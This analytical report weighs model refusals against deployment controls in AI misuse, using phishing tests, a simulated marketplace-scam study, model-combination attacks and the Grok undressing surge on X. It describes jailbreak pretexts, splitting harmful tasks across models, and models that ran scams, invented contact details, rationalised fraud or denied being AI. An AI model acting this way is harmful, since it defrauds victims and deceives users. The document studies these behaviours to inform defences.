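# Whether deployment infrastructure or model dispositions mainly determine misuse of AI systems

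## The question and how evidence could answer it

People use AI systems to write fraudulent messages, make fake sexual images of real people, break into computers and spread propaganda. Developers make this harder by training their models to refuse harmful requests. The deployment infrastructure around each model is also an obstacle, because it determines who has access to the model, which tools it can use, who pays for it and how its output reaches other people.

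Suppose a man wants a program that copies saved passwords from other people's computers. He asks a chatbot trained to decline such requests, and it declines. Next he tries a model that would probably write the program, but the company running it requires an identity document to open an account and closes accounts that ask for malware, so he backs out. Then he downloads a model that someone has altered so that it declines nothing. He runs it on his own machine, where no company sees what he types, and it writes the program. He still has to get the program onto a stranger's computer, past the spam filter and the virus scanner.

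It is an open question whether model dispositions or deployment infrastructure matters more to the overall misuse of AI systems, partly because these terms have no settled meaning.

### Terms

Misuse here means a person or group using an AI system to cause harm, whether or not the use breaks a rule. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) uses a similar definition, "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes". Both definitions exclude accidents.

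A model's disposition is what the trained model tends to do when asked, with no outside filter. It includes its trained refusals of certain requests. Deployment infrastructure is everything around the model that affects its use. Part of this is serving-side controls, which are measures run by the model's host, such as identity checks, access tiers, rate limits, monitoring and account bans. The rest is tooling, money, and distribution channels such as app stores, social networks and email. Tooling includes scaffolds, the code that lets a model carry out many steps by itself.

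*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, lists refusal training under "model deployment mitigations" and puts monitoring and access restrictions under their own headings. Under that classification a refusal would count as part of deployment, whereas this report treats it as a model disposition.

Developers usually teach a model to refuse in two stages. They first take a model that already predicts text and train it further on requests paired with good answers, including some harmful requests paired with polite refusals, so that it learns to imitate both. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), citing earlier experiments, reports that making these refusals about 5% of the training pairs is often enough for the model to respond safely to about 95% of harmful prompts. The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a scoring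 system grades them, and training shifts the model towards answers with higher grades.

How a model handles ambiguous requests depends partly on what its training rewards. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes OpenAI's older practice of training models either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on the user's apparent intent. This works for openly malicious requests but works badly for dual-use requests, which serve legitimate and harmful ends equally well. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered one technical question when it was worded neutrally, but refused to give the same information when the wording was slightly more suspicious. For GPT-5, OpenAI graded the answer itself, multiplying a safety score *s* by a helpfulness score *h*, each between 0 and 1, to get the reward. A seriously unsafe answer gets no reward however helpful it is, which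 encourages the model to give a safe partial answer instead of only complying fully or refusing.

However a disposition is trained into a model, it is stored in the model's parameters, and anyone who can change those parameters can train it away. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, cite experiments in which tiny amounts of further training cheaply overwrote such dispositions. This matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and alter.

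A company that keeps a model's parameters on its own servers can detect and limit misuse more easily, because every request and answer passes through those servers. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how the company uses this access. Classifiers, separate models that screen requests or answers, run alongside the conversation. When one flags a request, the company can add instructions to the model's prompt, stop the answer, or warn the user and eventually close the account. Other software summarizes individual exchanges, then searches an account's summaries for patterns that no single request would reveal, such as an automated influence campaign. Investigators also compare account activity with what they find on hacker forums. These measures don't cover what customers do with a text after copying it, or what they ask a competitor's model. The model itself has even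 less information than the company, and often cannot tell who is asking or why.

Classifiers do not always fit the distinction between deployment infrastructure and model dispositions. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) divides most defences into training that teaches refusal and filtering that blocks unsafe inputs before they reach the model, and older filters fit this division well. The system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) used separate input and output classifiers, both outside the main model, and raised the refusal rate by 0.38% on 5,000 sampled Claude conversations. Its successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) fits less well because it relies partly on the main model's own computation. It starts with a linear probe, a simple detector that reads the model's internal activations, and only then uses a combination of probe and external classifier.

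Whether classifiers count as infrastructure or as an extension of the model's judgement affects which side gets credit for preventing misuse. Suppose a trained model would still answer a thousand weapons questions, but a classifier blocks them all. The credit goes to infrastructure under the first category and to the model under the second. Classifiers count here as serving-side controls because the host switches them on and off, and they offer little protection once the model is on someone else's machine. Anderljung and Hazell mention that users of early versions of Stable Diffusion, a downloadable image generator, could disable its safety filter by removing a few lines of code. Readers who prefer the other category can instead credit the model with every answer that a classifier blocked. That could reverse the conclusion for hosted models, but it would change almost nothing for open-weight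 models.

### Three meanings of "mainly determines"

The claim that a factor mainly determines misuse may mean that changing it, with everything else held fixed, would affect misuse more than changing any other factor would. Which factor that is depends on the starting point. Removing refusals from a model would have little effect if a version without them already circulates, but it might have a large effect if the model is the most capable hosted one and has no available substitute.

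The claim that one factor mainly determines misuse may instead be about differences between observed cases. Suppose every large host offers a model that declines malware requests at about the same rate, while identity checks vary widely between hosts. Refusals would then explain almost none of the difference in misuse between hosts, even if they prevented most misuse at every host. Similarly, brakes explain little of the difference in accident rates between cars, since all cars have them. Case comparisons tend to produce this kind of finding, which is easy to misread as showing what would happen without the refusals.

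Or the claim may be about value for money, meaning which factor gives the greatest reduction in harm for its cost. The cost includes legitimate use that a safeguard gets in the way of, which Anderljung and Hazell call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. They score an intervention by multiplying two ratios:

- Value ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)
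- Targetedness ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of legitimate uses caught) × (average effect on misuses ÷ average effect on uses)

A high product favours intervening. They expect measures that act after someone has used an output to be better targeted, because more facts are available by then. They would still restrict the capability itself when later measures are too weak, the potential harm is large and a targeted restriction exists. A safeguard can do well on this test even if it addresses only a minor cause, because it is cheap and bothers few people.

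### Expected harm as a product

One formula makes it possible to compare safeguards that otherwise have little in common:

**expected harm = attempts × chance of getting usable help by any available route × chance that the help becomes harm × harm per success**

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, built a close relative of it. Their annual risk is

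*R* = *a* · *D* · ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

where *a* is the expected number of attempts, *D* the damage per success, *f*(*t*) the distribution of the time that people will put into an attempt, and *p*(*t*) the chance of success after time *t*. Safeguards enter through time. A person who makes *Q* requests a day to an unguarded model needs *r*/*Q* days for *r* requests. With safeguards he needs *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*), where *E*(*r*) is the time spent getting around them, which the developer estimates by paying testers to try. He reaches the same point later, and people who will not wait that long drop out. Subtracting the risk in a world without the assistant leaves its uplift, the extra that people can do with the system. (Marginal risk is a stricter measure: the risk a model adds to what existing models and other technology already allow.) Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly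 uncertain parameters. It also holds the number of attempts fixed, which real safeguards may not.

The four-term version splits *p* in two because getting help and turning it into harm can require quite different resources. This version holds for only one kind of attacker at a time. An expert may need no help but be able to turn it into harm easily, while a novice needs a lot and wastes most of it. Multiplying averages taken over both groups therefore gives the wrong total, so one has to calculate a total for each group and add them.

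| Safeguard | Term it mainly acts on |
|---|---|
| Refusal training | Chance of usable help, from that model |
| Classifiers | Chance of usable help, from that host |
| Identity checks and bans | Chance of usable help from that host; also attempts, if people fear being traced |
| Removing a misuse tool from app stores, advertising or payment systems | Attempts, because fewer casual users find or buy it; chance of usable help |
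| Spam filters, screening of laboratory orders, removal of fake accounts | Chance that help becomes harm |
| Faster repair, refunds, warning labels | Harm per success |
| Prosecution | Attempts |

Clymer and colleagues make the same distinction for what they call societal mitigations, such as hardening critical infrastructure. These mitigations don't change how much effort it takes to evade a model's safeguards, but they reduce either the chance that attempted misuse succeeds or the damage if it does.

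The table would be easier to use if each safeguard moved its own term and left the others alone. Displacement, the move of blocked users to another model, service or method, prevents that. The second term covers every route at once. If a person tries several routes, with independent chances of success *q*₁, *q*₂ and so on, the chance that at least one of them works is

1 − (1 − *q*₁)(1 − *q*₂)…(1 − *q*ₙ)

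When one of those chances is close to 1, lowering another hardly changes the result. The section on choosing where to put safeguards shows this with numbers. Real people do not try every route, however, and some stop at the first refusal. For those people, the order in which they try the routes matters, and a refusal from the best-known chatbot may be enough to stop them.

The other terms change as well. A blocked user who settles for a weaker model gets worse help, which is less likely to lead to harm. One who switches from a monitored host to a model on his own machine also avoids the people who might have reported him to the police. And easy help can draw in people who would never have started. Anderljung and Hazell accept that determined actors may get around restrictions by training their own models, but still think it worthwhile to reduce the number of people able to cause harm. That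 seems right, but the benefit depends on how many blocked users switch to another model, which is rarely known.

### What the evidence can show

In a natural experiment, researchers measure misuse before and after a change they did not arrange, such as a company switching off a feature on a particular day. This bears directly on the claim about intervention, but companies seldom change one thing at a time. Yuan and colleagues had this problem when they compared o3 with GPT-5, which differ in architecture, training data and general ability as well as in safety training, so they also trained a matched pair of models that differed only in safety training. The matched pair isolates the effect of safety training, although the comparison of production models is closer to real use. Both comparisons measure answers to prompts, not the harm that might follow. A natural experiment in the outside world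 can measure something closer to harm, but a fall in misuse on one platform may hide an unmeasured rise on another.

Randomised trials are the cleanest measure of uplift because they assign people at random to work with or without an AI system. No ethical trial lets participants commit the crime, so researchers score a substitute, such as a written plan or a harmless laboratory task. The participants are volunteers working to a deadline, without the motive or time that a real attacker might have. Because researchers recruit them, a trial also cannot measure how many people would have attempted misuse on their own.

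Developers' reports of banned accounts cover large numbers of real users. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) reports 1.1 million banned accounts for July to December 2024 and 36,000 appeals, of which 1,500 (about 4%) succeeded. That percentage is not the rate of mistaken bans, since some people banned by mistake will have gone elsewhere instead of appealing. The larger problem is that such figures include only the violations that the company detected. A rise may mean more misuse, better detection or one persistent group opening thousands of accounts. No such figures exist for models that people run on their own machines.

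Incident collections cover more than one company. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) describes the main ones as consisting of incidents from publicly available news reports. Their size can mislead because several reports may cover the same incident. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) cites a count for the AI Incident Database of 5,499 reports on 1,366 distinct incidents, about four per incident. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) explain that the raw numbers cannot serve as a trend because they combine how readily people report incidents, how widely they use AI, and how often a given amount of use does harm. News-based collections also lean towards sudden, dramatic events reported in English.

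One of their worked examples, on chatbots and self-harm, is not about misuse but shows why harms are hard to count. The database held two matching incidents for 2024 and twelve for 2025. The estimated number of harms behind those entries rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025, because a single entry may describe one person or a whole population of users. Such databases do give a firm lower bound on how much harm occurred. Mandatory reporting might eventually give better counts, but existing requirements are narrow, and Mengesha and colleagues found none specific to AI outside the European Union, California and (from 2027) New York.

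The best-known study of misuse cases has the same limits. For *Generative AI Misuse* (2024), Marchal, Xu and colleagues at Google DeepMind and other parts of Google gathered media reports from January 2023 to March 2024. They used a tool that scans news sites and social media, and added a manual search. After removing duplicates and irrelevant items, they had 191 cases. Two of the researchers read each report and sorted the tactics into uses of a system's ordinary capabilities and attacks on the system itself, such as jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model past its own restrictions.

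Nearly nine in ten cases involved ordinary capabilities, and most took little technical skill. The most common aims were to sway public opinion (27%), to make money from products or services (21%) and to commit fraud (18%). Researchers testing the systems carried out almost all the attacks on them. Marchal and colleagues found only two examples outside such testing: a tool that artists use to spoil their pictures as training data, and a chatbot that offers uncensored answers.

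The sample cannot show how much refusals matter, even though the people in it rarely had to break through one. It includes only misuse that happened and that somebody reported, so it leaves out anyone who gave up after a refusal. It would contain mostly easy misuse of ordinary features whether refusals stopped most serious requests or hardly anyone made them. Marchal and colleagues also warn that jailbreaks may often go unpublicised, so the count of two jailbreaks is probably too low.

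Much of the sample does not involve chatbots. Of the 258 links that Marchal and colleagues drew between a tactic and a medium, 78 were to text. Impersonation, the most frequent tactic, involved audio or video in 49 of its 56 links, and how well a language model refuses requests has little bearing on voice cloning. The collection also ends in March 2024, and they expected the pattern to change as models gained capabilities and began to act more independently.

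## Phishing and fraud, where harmful requests look ordinary

The sender of a phishing email tries to get the reader to open a link or attachment in order to steal passwords, card details or money. Phishing is the lead example in an argument that a model's refusals can do little to prevent misuse.

### The missing-context argument

The argument comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI safety is not a model property* (March 2024). In their own small tests, language models wrote persuasive phishing emails tailored to particular people. They doubt that safety training can prevent this, for the following reasons:

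1. A phishing email is an ordinary email. It may say that a project deadline is close and that the reader needs to open a link.
2. The malicious part is the attachment or the web page behind the link.
3. The attacker asks the model only for the email, so nothing in the request distinguishes it from an honest one.
4. The model must therefore either help the attacker or refuse ordinary emails too, including marketing.

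Better training would not solve this. Narayanan and Kapoor regard jailbreaks as potentially fixable, but even a model that nobody could jailbreak would have no information about the page behind the link. They conclude that defences against misuse must be mainly outside models, where attackers use the output. For phishing, that means email scanners and blacklists of web addresses, which work whether a person or a model wrote the text.

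They make exceptions for content that is a problem however it is used, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material and memorised copyrighted text. They had also listed sexual images made without the subject's consent, but withdrew that example after a reader pointed out that a model cannot tell whether the subject consented. They still think developers can reasonably have their models refuse to make any nude images. Missing context therefore rules out refusals only where refusing every similar request would burden honest users too much, as it would with email.

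*AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe's May 2024 reply, argues that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes on the system or setting around it. O'Keefe objects to blanket statements that exclude either. Since Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions, they and O'Keefe disagree mostly about how common the exceptions are. For fraud, how common they are depends on how often the model has enough information to recognise it.

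### Requests that state their purpose

The wording of some requests reveals the fraud. For Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam* (September 2025), reporters asked six chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok and Meta AI) for emails that would defraud older people. The chatbots mostly refused when the reporters made the purpose clear, but all of them complied after mild persuasion or a simple pretext, such as research on phishing or a novel about a scam operation. ChatGPT, running on GPT-5, first objected that the email would be a scam, then wrote three when the tester added "Please help." Refusals were also inconsistent. Grok declined to write an email asking older people for their life savings, but wrote one a few minutes later when a reporter made the same request in a new session.

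Fred Heiding, a Harvard researcher who worked with Reuters on the story, also ran a more systematic test. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) gave 40 prompts to each of six models from the same companies. The prompts came in four groups of ten: direct requests for phishing, requests that claimed academic authority, requests with no context, and requests stating that the safety filters were off. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 complied least often. The other four models each complied with at least 70% of the prompts in one or more groups.

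Missing context explains only some of these failures. Meta AI wrote one email for the study after being told that the goal was to "scam users for money". It had the context it needed to refuse, so better training could have prevented this. Another prompt was for a message in which a grandchild in distress asks a grandparent to send money quickly. A novelist, or a bank preparing a warning for its customers, might want the same text. Heiding and Lermen counted writing the message as a safety failure, but a model that refused this prompt would also refuse the novelist and the bank.

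The research pretext falls between these two. It turns an openly harmful request into a dual-use one, because some people do study phishing. Refusing openly worded requests therefore mainly stops people who don't think to lie or don't bother. That group could still be large, but neither test measured its size.

### Clicks among older volunteers

Reuters and Heiding then tested nine of the emails on 108 older volunteers in California, who had agreed to take part in a study about emails. The reporters had generated several dozen emails and picked the nine that seemed most convincing. These came from five of the chatbots, not including Gemini. Each volunteer received one to three emails. Twelve people (11%) clicked a link, which took them to a page explaining the study.

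| Chatbot | Emails sent | Emails that drew a click |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | 91 | 8 |
| Grok | 83 | 3 |
| DeepSeek | 40 | 0 |
| ChatGPT | 33 | 0 |
| Claude | 22 | 1 |

(The rows add up to 269, although Heiding and Lermen give the total as 268.)

The table does not show which chatbot is the most persuasive, and Reuters warns against reading it that way. If every email had the same 4.5% chance of getting a click, a set of 33 emails would get none about 22% of the time, so ChatGPT's lack of clicks may be luck.

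That 4.5% is the overall click rate per email, so it can be compared with a figure that Reuters cites from the security company Proofpoint. Proofpoint found that 5.8% of the millions of test phishing emails that companies sent to their own staff succeeded. The chatbots' emails did no better, although retired volunteers may respond differently from office workers, and people who know they are in a study may be more careful than usual.

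The test had no human-written emails for comparison, so it cannot measure uplift. An earlier study led by Heiding, which Reuters also describes, found that ChatGPT's phishing emails could be as effective on university students as human-written ones. If that holds more widely, a model's refusal slows a fraudster down, and perhaps makes his English less fluent, more than it makes his emails less persuasive.

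### Splitting a task between models

An attacker may not need a pretext. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) studied attackers who split a task into a difficult part that looks harmless and an easy part that is plainly harmful. The attacker uses a capable model with strong refusals for the difficult part and a weaker model that rarely refuses for the easy part, so neither model has to accept a request it would normally refuse.

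They divided tasks in two ways. In manual decomposition, a person chooses how to split the task. For example, the capable model writes secure code and the weak model then adds a security flaw. In automated decomposition, the weak model proposes three related but harmless tasks, the capable model solves them, and the weak model uses those solutions as examples when it attempts the original task.

The table gives some of the success rates. For each model alone, it shows the better of two attempts, one with a single prompt and one in which the same model did every part.

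| Task | Weak model alone | Capable model alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code with a planted flaw (Llama 2 70B, Claude 3 Opus) | 3% | 0% | 43% |
| Code with a planted flaw (Mistral 7B, Claude 3 Opus) | 24% | 0% | 50% |
| Hacking scripts (Mixtral 8x7B, Claude 3 Opus) | 11% | 2% | 22% |
| Nude images in unrealistic settings (Stable Diffusion 1.5, DALL-E 3) | 2% | 0% | 30% |

In a fourth task, the models wrote tweets to lower simulated users' opinion of a politician. The combination again beat either model alone, and by a wider margin when the same tweets had to persuade two users at once.

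The first row shows the largest gain. Mixtral's success rate on the flawed-code task rose only from 25% to 31% with Claude 3 Opus. The language model GPT-4 graded the code and scripts, and the programming and hacking tasks were synthetic. All the models are now old. Jones and colleagues found that combinations generally worked better as either model improved, so newer pairs may well do better.

These results also show a limit of the formula for independent routes. With chances of 3% and 0%, it gives an overall chance of 3%, but the measured rate was 43%. The formula applies when attackers try each model separately, whereas these attackers used the models together.

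A developer who tested Claude 3 Opus alone on the flawed-code task would have correctly found that it produced no harmful output, but would have missed what it contributed to the pair. Jones and colleagues therefore recommend testing a model alongside others that attackers can get, and repeating the tests after release, because each new model creates new combinations. Such testing would give developers a better estimate of the risk but not necessarily a way to reduce it, because honest users often want the same help from the capable model. Phishing is an even simpler case than the tasks they tested, because the email is the harmless part and the attacker can add the link himself.

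### When the model runs the scam

A model that runs a whole conversation with a victim needs more information than one that writes a single email. Its instructions have to cover what to offer and how to collect the money, and those details may reveal the fraud.

In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) gave ten recent models the role of an online marketplace seller who offers free patio furniture and charges for delivery. In the real scam, the buyer pays the fee and the furniture never arrives. The instructions, which didn't include the word "scam", were to get the buyer to send $70, or half of it in advance if the buyer hesitated, to discourage collection in person and to refuse cash. The same model played the buyer, with one of four personalities ranging from credulous to guarded. Each model had 120 conversations, and in 737 of the 1,200 the buyer paid some or all of the fee in advance.

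| Model | Seller refused or warned the buyer | Buyer paid in advance | Seller accepted payment on delivery | Buyer walked away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1 | 104 | 2 | 13 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 102 | 10 | 8 |
| Kimi K3 | 13 | 99 | 4 | 3 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | 0 | 92 | 1 | 26 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol Pro | 0 | 90 | 29 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0 | 89 | 12 | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 78 | 41 | 0 |
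| Muse Spark | 55 | 58 | 1 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 7 | 25 | 88 | 0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 120 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(Five conversations ended without a clear result.)

Counting only refusals would misrepresent these models. Claude Opus 5.5 refused or warned the buyer in only seven conversations, but it usually agreed to payment on delivery, so the buyer lost nothing. The guarded buyer paid in 21% of the conversations in which the seller complied, while each of the other three personalities paid in 87% or more. Guarded buyers wanted proof that they could find the seller again, and some models invented it. Kimi made up a phone number in 16 of its conversations with guarded buyers, and the buyer paid in all 16.

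Recognising the scam helped prevent it, but not reliably. In 472 conversations, the seller treated the arrangement as a possible scam in its messages or logged reasoning, and the buyer still paid in 133 of them. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the seller in 65 of those 133. In one, it reasoned that the arrangement was legitimate because it did "intend to deliver", although it had no furniture.

Real victims may pay far less often than these buyers did. The buyers were models whose instructions mentioned a simulation, and because each model played both sides, a high score may reflect a gullible buyer as much as a skilful seller. Grok 4.7's result does not have that problem, because the model refused in its first message in 110 of 120 conversations. Its predecessor had written a fake charity email for Reuters in 2025. The two tasks are too different to measure a trend, but Grok 4.7 shows that a model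 can refuse to take part in a fraud even when its instructions don't call it fraud.

That supports O'Keefe, but it may not reduce fraud much, because a scammer can choose the most willing model. The model fees for DeepSeek, Nemotron, Qwen and GLM came to less than half a cent per payment, so a scammer whom Grok refuses loses almost nothing by switching. Squire tested only the conversation. A real scammer would also need a marketplace listing, an account that survives moderation and a way to move the money.

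### What a host can learn from a whole account

Narayanan and Kapoor think it is far easier for a host to identify misuse afterwards by reviewing an account's whole history than to build safety into the model.

Moving a check outside the model does not help if the check has only the same text to work with. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied romance-baiting, in which scammers spend weeks building an emotional bond before steering the victim into a fake investment. They ran such conversations through Llama Guard 3, Google's Perspective and OpenAI's Moderation API, which detected none of them. These filters are deployment infrastructure, but they had little to detect because most of the messages were simply friendly and supportive.

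A case in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) shows how much a wider view can add. A China-based studio ran more than 20 dating apps advertised as fully human, but Claude ran about three in four profiles. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these personas exchanged messages with at least 25,000 people, who had to buy in-app coins once they used up their message quota. Claude's instructions resembled those for an ordinary role-play or companion app. It stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, including a few in which it noted the harm in its reasoning. Anthropic banned the accounts, but only after the apps had reached these users.

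Part of that deception was an instruction that the personas never reveal they were automated. A model trained never to deny being an AI could have spoiled the scheme without any information about the business behind it. The systems from the major vendors that Gressel and colleagues tested denied being AI even when asked directly. Training models not to do this would frustrate some users who want a fictional character to stay in character, but it would inconvenience users much less than refusing to write emails.

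Attackers can also keep a host from seeing all their activity by spreading it across accounts. An Iranian operator described in the same Anthropic report built phishing pages and malware through free accounts in 16 single-user organisations. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic's safeguards were less consistent when the operator split the work into small tasks across later sessions.

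### From message to money

Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in or around romance-baiting operations, most of them trafficking survivors. Many of these operations run from guarded compounds in Southeast Asia. In one Myanmar division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff made first contact with victims and built their trust. The other 13% handled management, money laundering and the final push for large payments.

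Language models are well suited to the work of that 87%. Three former forced labourers told Reuters that they had routinely used ChatGPT in the compounds for translation, role-playing and replies to victims. In a week-long experiment with 22 participants, Gressel and colleagues found that people complied with 46% of an AI agent's requests, compared with 18% of a human operator's. The sample is small, but the result gives operators little reason to think that they would lose victims by automating. Software also does not need a compound that police can raid, so automation would remove one place where the authorities can intervene.

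The scam still depends on other companies' systems. Scammers contact people through dating sites, social networks and "wrong number" texts, so platforms and telephone networks can stop some attempts by closing accounts or blocking messages. But replacing a closed account is fairly cheap, since the identity documents used to open one cost $70 to $100. Scammers also move victims who seem promising to encrypted apps, partly to avoid the social network's checks.

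Defenders can also stop phishing at the email stage. The head of the cyberfraud unit at BMO, a North American bank, told Reuters that the bank blocks 150,000 to 200,000 phishing emails to its employees each month. That figure doesn't include the phishing emails that get past its filters. If 200,000 blocked emails were 99% of the total, about 2,000 would still arrive. If they were 90%, about 22,000 would. Heiding and Lermen expect filters that look for known wording to become less effective, because a model can word every email differently. They favour checks that do not depend on the text, such as verifying who sent a message and checking the identity of anyone buying a web domain.

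A bank can stop a fraudulent payment even after the victim has believed the message. Thomas Gan, an 85-year-old retired physician who clicked on one of the test emails, told Reuters that he had recently given his card details to a real scammer and that his bank had blocked the $200 charge. Romance-baiting is probably harder for a bank to catch, because the victims want to make the payments. The scammers often let them withdraw small "profits" first, which makes the investment look real.

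The missing-context problem affects these later checks too. The dating-app studio built its apps to behave differently during Apple's and Google's reviews, and it could hide the part that sent users to outside payment companies. An app reviewer who never sees the payment page has much the same problem as a model that has only the text of the email.

Much fraud gets past all of these defences. Americans aged 60 and over reported losing nearly $4.9 billion to online fraud in 2024, according to FBI figures that Heiding and Lermen cite. None of these studies followed the same attempts from the first request to the final payment, so they cannot show whether refusals or later checks prevented more losses. BMO's count includes emails that people wrote themselves, and the refusal tests used researchers and reporters, not criminals. Google retrained Gemini after Reuters reported its findings to the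 company. The retraining might have served as a natural experiment, but Google declined to detail the changes. Even if it had fixed the problem completely, fraudsters could still have used the five other chatbots that had complied.

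## Grok's image editing on X

In January 2026 X, Elon Musk's social network, announced two restrictions on Grok's image tool within a week. The tool's output was public, so outsiders could count the images before and after. This made the case closer to a natural experiment than Google's with Gemini.

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI (now called SpaceXAI), the Musk company that owns X. A user can reply to someone else's photograph on X, tag Grok's public account and ask for a change, and Grok posts the edited picture as a public reply. In late December 2025, huge numbers of users began asking for pictures of women, and some children, in bikinis or transparent clothing.

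### How the surge began

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | xAI adds a "spicy" mode for adult content to Grok's own website |
| 17–27 December | Scattered undressing requests to the public account, then a rise |
| 29 December | X introduces one-click editing of posted photographs |
| 31 December | Musk posts a Grok picture of himself in a bikini |
| 2 January 2026 | Requests peak |
| 8–9 January | X limits the public account's image tools to paying subscribers |
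| 14 January | X announces a block on editing real people into revealing clothing |

Grok would make such images long before the surge. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) cites a news report from May 2025 that Grok would "remove her clothes" in public on X. In August, campaigners warned that xAI's image generator was "essentially a nudification tool waiting to be weaponised", according to a Reuters report that Aaj News published as *Elon Musk’s Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos*.

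The increase also started slightly before one-click editing was introduced. Using X's search, the Indian news site The Quint traced the earliest recent request that Grok fulfilled to 17 December. Requests increased on 27 December, and there were hundreds by 30 December. The Independent dates the editing feature to 29 December, so the feature cannot have started the trend, although it may have made it much bigger.

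### Two estimates of the number of images

In the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) estimated that Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women between 31 December and 8 January. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in total in those nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before, according to a company that collects posts on X. The reporters ran 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January through two AI models, one that identified images containing women and one that classified images as sexual or not. They also checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the images were sexualised images of women, which gives 1.8 million when applied to the total.

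The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in the eleven days from 29 December to 8 January. It took a random sample of 20,000 from a total of 4.6 million images and classified them with the help of AI. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, were sexualised. The CCDH judged that 101 were sexualised images of children, which scales up to about 23,000. It counted an image as sexualised if it showed someone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual.

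The estimates differ mostly because the newspaper's covers only women, while the CCDH's also covers men and children. The Independent puts the CCDH's figure for women at almost two million, close to the newspaper's. The extra two days explain little of the difference, since applying the CCDH's 65% to the newspaper's 4.4 million images would still give nearly 2.9 million. The newspaper's reporters also describe their figure as conservative.

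Random sampling error is small for the CCDH's main figure, at about 30,000 images either way. It is proportionally larger for the images of children, where a count of 101 is compatible with a true total of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Mistakes in judging age could matter more than sampling error. In *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) examined a different 20,000 images, from 25 December to 1 January, for the Paris nonprofit AI Forensics. A model classified about 2% of them as showing someone aged 18 or younger. Bouchaud then reviewed that group by hand and found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal clothing. The two samples cover different dates, but the threefold difference between 30 and 101 suggests that the estimate for children depends heavily on who classifies the images and how.

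Neither estimate measures consent. The CCDH did not examine the original photographs or the prompts, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Its total could therefore include people who asked for edits of themselves, and people who do not exist. Bouchaud's data suggest that this was not the usual case. About 95% of the posts that tagged Grok were replies, and in 97.5% of those the person tagging Grok had not written the original post. (These figures cover every kind of request, and only about a quarter or more were for images.)

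Both estimates also count only public images, leaving out those that people made privately in Grok's app or on its website.

### The effect of the paywall

From 8 January (9 January in Europe), Grok's public account told users without a subscription that they would have to pay to generate or edit images. Conger and colleagues say that this reduced the number of images significantly, but give no figure. Genevieve Oh, a social media researcher, supplied hourly counts to WIRED for an article by Tenbarge, in *Grok Is Being Used to Mock and Strip Women in Hijabs*. Converting the available numbers to daily rates gives a rough before and after:

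| Period | All images per day | Sexualised images per day |
|---|---|---|
| 22–30 December | 35,000 | not measured |
| 31 December–8 January | 490,000 | 200,000 (women only) |
| 7 January | not measured | 185,000 |
| After the paywall | not measured | 36,000 |

The first two rows are averages from the New York Times figures, and the last two are Oh's hourly counts multiplied by 24. Oh's count fell by about 80%, from more than 7,700 an hour to more than 1,500. Tenbarge does not say exactly when Oh made the later count. The categories may also differ slightly, because Tenbarge calls the earlier images "sexualized" and the later ones "harmful".

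The 80% fall is about what the paywall would produce if paying users carried on as before and almost nobody else subscribed. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief, reports that verified users, who are mostly subscribers, made 22% of the account's images before the paywall and virtually all of them afterwards. Twenty-two per cent of 7,700 is about 1,700, slightly more than Oh's later figure. The match may be partly coincidence, because the 22% includes harmless images. Still, it suggests that the paywall stopped most people who had been using the public account for free, and that few of them were willing to pay the $8 that X was asking some users for.

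Some users may have switched to a free route. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) notes that the separate Grok app still made pictures without a subscription. *X’s half-assed attempt to paywall Grok doesn’t block free image editing* (Belanger, 2026) reported that users could still edit images for free on X too. Nobody seems to have counted how many people used these routes after the change. The 80% is therefore an estimate of the fall in public images only. If any users switched, the fall in all sexualised images must have been smaller.

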